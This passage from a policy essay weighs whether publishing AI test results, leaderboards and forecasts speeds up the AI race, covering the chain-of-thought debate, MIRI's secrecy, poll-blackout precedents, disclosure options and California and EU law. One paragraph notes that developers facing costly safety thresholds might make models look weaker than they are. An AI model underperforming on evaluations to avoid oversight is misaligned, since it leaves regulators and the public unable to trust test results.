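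Conjecture's example was chain-of-thought prompting, which means asking a model to reason step by step in writing. For some time, few people outside a small circle around the game AI Dungeon knew of it. Once it became widely known, developers trained their models to do it, which improved them significantly. Conjecture concluded that the delay had slowed AI down drastically. Christiano used the same example to argue the opposite. He wrote that people discovered the method several times within two months of GPT-3's release, and that it failed to spread because few people had access to GPT-3 and it didn't yet work very well.

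The two accounts agree that some people knew about the method early. Earlier publicity would have sped up progress if ignorance held everyone else back, but if the models were too weak, it would have made little difference until better ones arrived. GPT-3 came out in mid-2020 and the best-known paper on the method in January 2022, so earlier publicity could have saved developers about a year and a half at most.

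Conjecture also argued that a small speed-up now can have much larger effects later, because progress compounds. A critic replied in the post's discussion that this is wrong if progress is simply exponential. Suppose capability doubles every year, and a discovery raises it by 10% at once. Developers would otherwise have needed about seven weeks to make that progress, so every later milestone comes about seven weeks sooner, however far away it is.

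The effect grows over time if a publication raises the rate of progress, for instance by drawing in more investment every year. If progress is 5% faster from now on, a milestone four years away arrives about 10 weeks early, and one eight years away about 20 weeks early. Forecasts and rankings would speed up progress mainly through investment and motivation, so Conjecture's worry applies more to them than to a single research discovery.

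The two sides also disagree about who has to prove their case. Conjecture wanted overwhelming evidence before anyone sped up AI, because doing so already brings money and prestige and any one group can act without the others' consent. Christiano thought neither choice was safe by default, since an attempt to limit public understanding could also end in catastrophe. Courts that ruled on poll blackouts disagreed in a similar way.

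In 2018 the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which Yudkowsky co-founded, announced that it would keep most new results private unless it had a specific reason to release them. Axios' *Breaking with tradition, AI research group goes radio silent* (2018) called this the most extreme reaction to worries about openness that the outlet had seen. MIRI's *2018 Update* (2018) explains that a theoretical insight about making AI safe might also help people make it more powerful, and that it is hard to tell in advance whether it will. It also reports that researchers thought more freely in closed meetings, where they didn't have to consider the consequences of each idea before mentioning it.

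MIRI expected substantial drawbacks from keeping its research private. It would find it harder to recruit researchers, raise money and get useful criticism, and outsiders might waste time rediscovering its results. An evaluator would lose even more by withholding its work, because an evaluation is useful only to people who hear about it, whereas MIRI was working on a research problem that it could in principle solve in private. MIRI has since made policy and public communication its main focus, which it can't do in secret.

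### How developers differ from voters

Poll blackouts are the closest legal precedent for restricting the publication of AI results, but a blackout is less likely to work on developers than on voters.

There are very few leading AI developers, so withholding a result from most of them may be less effective than withholding a poll from most voters. A blackout that keeps a poll from nine voters in ten removes most of the poll's effect. But if a rule keeps a test result from four of the five leading AI developers, the fifth may still speed up, and the other four will notice.

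AI developers also have far more private information than voters do. A poll blackout hides the figures from voters, whose behaviour it aims to protect, while a few insiders still see them. In AI, the insiders are the developers a blackout would be meant to slow down, so it would hide less from them than from governments and the public.

Developers compete repeatedly, so they can learn what a publisher's delays usually mean. Suppose an evaluator finds a large jump in capability in one model out of ten and always delays those results, but also delays 5% of ordinary results for unrelated reasons. A rival who notices a delay can then infer a 69% chance that the model made such a jump. The evaluator can avoid this by delaying every result for the same length of time, but that also holds back the harmless ones.

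A poll blackout can also end once people have voted, because publishing the hidden polls can no longer affect the election. AI development has no equivalent date, and a capability result published six months late may still make a rival hurry if it describes something the rival can't yet do. A permanent restriction would be much harder to defend than the short blackouts that courts and international bodies have mostly accepted. A temporary restriction is useful mainly if people use the time, for example to fix a dangerous flaw or negotiate an agreement.

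### Options between full publication and secrecy

| Option | Who would still know the full result | Would it leak? | Would it bind foreign rivals? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed delay | The developer, the evaluator and anyone who can test the model | Easily after the model's release, less so before | No, though they would also get the news later |
| Confidential sharing | The developer, the evaluator and chosen officials | Probably, if many people have access | No, and their governments might spy on the results |
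| Thresholds instead of ranks | The developer and the evaluator | Exact scores might, and rivals can test released models | No, but evaluators could apply the thresholds to any model they can test |
| Coarse bands | The developer and the evaluator | As for thresholds | Only on leaderboards that use bands |
| Required disclosure of methods | Everyone | There is nothing to leak | Yes, if they want a place on the leaderboard |

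A fixed delay would leave the public further behind now than it would have a few years ago. The best score on FrontierMath rose by about six points a month in 2026, so a three-month delay would have hidden about 18 points of progress. A leaderboard published two months late would often show a former leader in first place. That might be useful to someone who wants to stop people from watching the race, but it would be nearly useless to customers. A delay could also make pacing harder, as it does in Fudenberg and Koh's model.

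A short delay is more useful when an evaluator finds that an unreleased model can break into common software. Waiting a few weeks to publish gives the software's developers time to fix it. The evaluator would still have to warn them confidentially at once.

If results are shared in confidence instead of published, the people who can require more safety work still get them. Developers may also be more candid with evaluators who promise not to publish everything, much as MIRI's researchers were with each other. But confidentiality gets harder to maintain as more people see the results. If each of 100 people has an independent 1% chance of leaking a result in a given year, there is about a 63% chance that at least one of them will.

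The *AI 2040 transparency plan*, which accompanies a proposal for the United States and China to control AI development together, estimates that about 47% of algorithms would leak if researchers worked inside secure sites and auditors released edited reports. About 14% would leak even if the researchers couldn't leave or send any information out. These are very rough guesses by people who say they are not security experts. Test results would probably leak more easily than algorithms, because someone can pass on a score in one sentence.

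Secrecy also leaves decisions to fewer people. Kokotajlo expects that China would learn about a secret American AGI project anyway, as the Soviet Union learned about the Manhattan Project while most of Congress knew nothing about it. Officials who received confidential results might still respond by racing. The US Air Force's secret estimates of Soviet missiles, for example, didn't lead to restraint.

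**Thresholds and bands.** Evaluators could publish only whether a model has passed a set level, such as the ability to carry out a cyberattack without help. This would warn the public about danger without showing that one company is 0.3 points ahead of another. Developers might still compete to be the first to pass a level that sounds impressive. If passing it triggered expensive safety rules, they would have a reason to make their models look weaker, as they would under a limit on pretraining loss.

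Bands would group models with similar scores. If Epoch AI had put every model within five points of the top score in one unranked leading group, that group would have included both Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5 Pro when Gemini 3 Pro came out about three points ahead. No one could then have reported a new leader on this index. Readers would lose very little where scores are almost tied, but the French election study suggests that hiding which model is narrowly first could still matter to backers.

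Publishing bands instead of exact ranks would shift some of the pressure to companies near the edge of a band, because a company just below the leading group would have a strong incentive to catch up. Anyone with access to the tests could also work out the exact ranking. But a newspaper is less likely to report a ranking that it has to calculate itself, and many backers would never see it.

**Disclosing methods.** A leaderboard could require companies to state how many private versions of a model they tested and whether they tuned it for the test. Forecasters could give a median date as well as the single most likely year, which might have prevented some of the confusion over *AI 2027*. These disclosures would correct results that make rivals look closer, or AGI look nearer, than they are, but they wouldn't change how a rival reacts to an accurate result. Evaluators would still need to keep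 some test questions private so that developers couldn't train on them, and might leave out details that would help others build better agents, as ARC Evals did.

Another option is to publish far more than companies do now. The *AI 2040 transparency plan* prefers making almost all AI research public, although it estimates that about 67% of algorithms would then reach secret projects. It argues that companies race to find better algorithms because they can keep them to themselves. If competitors could immediately use every discovery, companies would have little reason to take risks to find it first. For example, no company would gain an advantage by developing AI that reasons in a form people can't read.

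According to the plan, a partial version would do much less to remove this incentive, because companies could still keep their best ideas secret. The plan also depends on an agreement between the United States and China that doesn't exist. Public test scores alone don't remove the incentive, because they show who is ahead without giving rivals the method.

### What the law requires and forbids

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) already requires developers of the most advanced AI models to publish a report by the time they release a new one. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must include summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk, such as the risk of an AI-enabled attack that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people. They must also publish a framework describing the thresholds they use to identify dangerous capabilities. A large developer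 that waited until three months after release to publish its risk results would break this law.

For unreleased models, the law requires large developers to send California's Office of Emergency Services confidential summaries of the risks from models they use internally, every three months or on another reasonable schedule. The office must limit access to staff who need the information, and the summaries are exempt from public records requests. The public can therefore remain unaware of a capability for most of Kokotajlo's three to nine months.

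Developers may remove material from their published documents to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, but they must describe what kind of information they removed and why. A company would have to read the public safety exception very broadly to remove a figure because it might make rivals hurry, and the same reading would let companies hide almost any embarrassing result.

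The law covers companies that train advanced models. It doesn't require anyone to publish a ranking, a forecast or a loss curve, and it places no duties on evaluators such as METR. *Trust but Verify* (2026), a Carnegie Endowment report, says the law is meant to generate evidence about AI risks for future policy. Restricting publication would work against that purpose. New York and Illinois have passed similar laws. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) argues that mandatory transparency is the right starting point because AI changes too fast for detailed rules.

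In November 2026, the California governor's office recommended independent testing throughout a model's training and use, and more openness about AI that does AI research (Governor of California, *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger*, 2026). Under these proposals, the state could also order a dangerous model shut down. Moses (2026), in *California State Politics AI Safety Overview*, expects the federal government to oppose any binding safety requirement. If the proposals become law, more people outside each company will know about its unreleased models, so rules on who may see the test results will matter more.

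The European Union similarly mixes public and confidential reporting. Its AI Act has applied to new general-purpose models since August 2025, and enforcement is due to begin a year later, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025). Companies can follow a voluntary code to show that they comply, though its safety chapter is relevant only to the few companies with the most advanced models (European Commission, *GPAI code of practice*). Under that chapter, companies send full safety reports to the EU's AI Office and publish summaries where needed to assess or reduce serious risks (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, 2025). The summaries may leave out sensitive commercial information.

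Neither system forbids outsiders from publishing their own results, and an American law that did so would probably be unconstitutional. The First Amendment limits government restrictions on speech, and courts are especially reluctant to let the government stop a publication before it appears (prior restraint). In *New York Times v. United States* (1971), the Supreme Court refused to stop newspapers from printing a secret history of the Vietnam War. In *Mills v. Alabama* (1966), it struck down a law that made it a crime to publish an editorial on election day urging people to vote a particular way.

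The US government has occasionally succeeded in blocking publication temporarily. In 1979 a federal judge barred the magazine *The Progressive* from publishing an article about how a hydrogen bomb works, but the government dropped the case after others published similar information. A ban on publishing AI test scores would be harder to justify, because a test score is far less dangerous than a bomb design. Rivals could also often find the same information elsewhere.

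Voluntary restraint is easier because the First Amendment doesn't stop an evaluator from deciding to wait, or a developer from making confidentiality a condition of access. Rival companies have less freedom to agree to withhold results. In *FTC v. Indiana Federation of Dentists* (1986), the Supreme Court ruled against dentists who had jointly refused to send X-rays to insurers. The dentists argued that insurers might misread the X-rays and refuse to pay for treatment that patients needed. The court rejected the idea that competitors could withhold information because customers might use it badly. AI companies that jointly withheld test scores would have to explain why their case was different.
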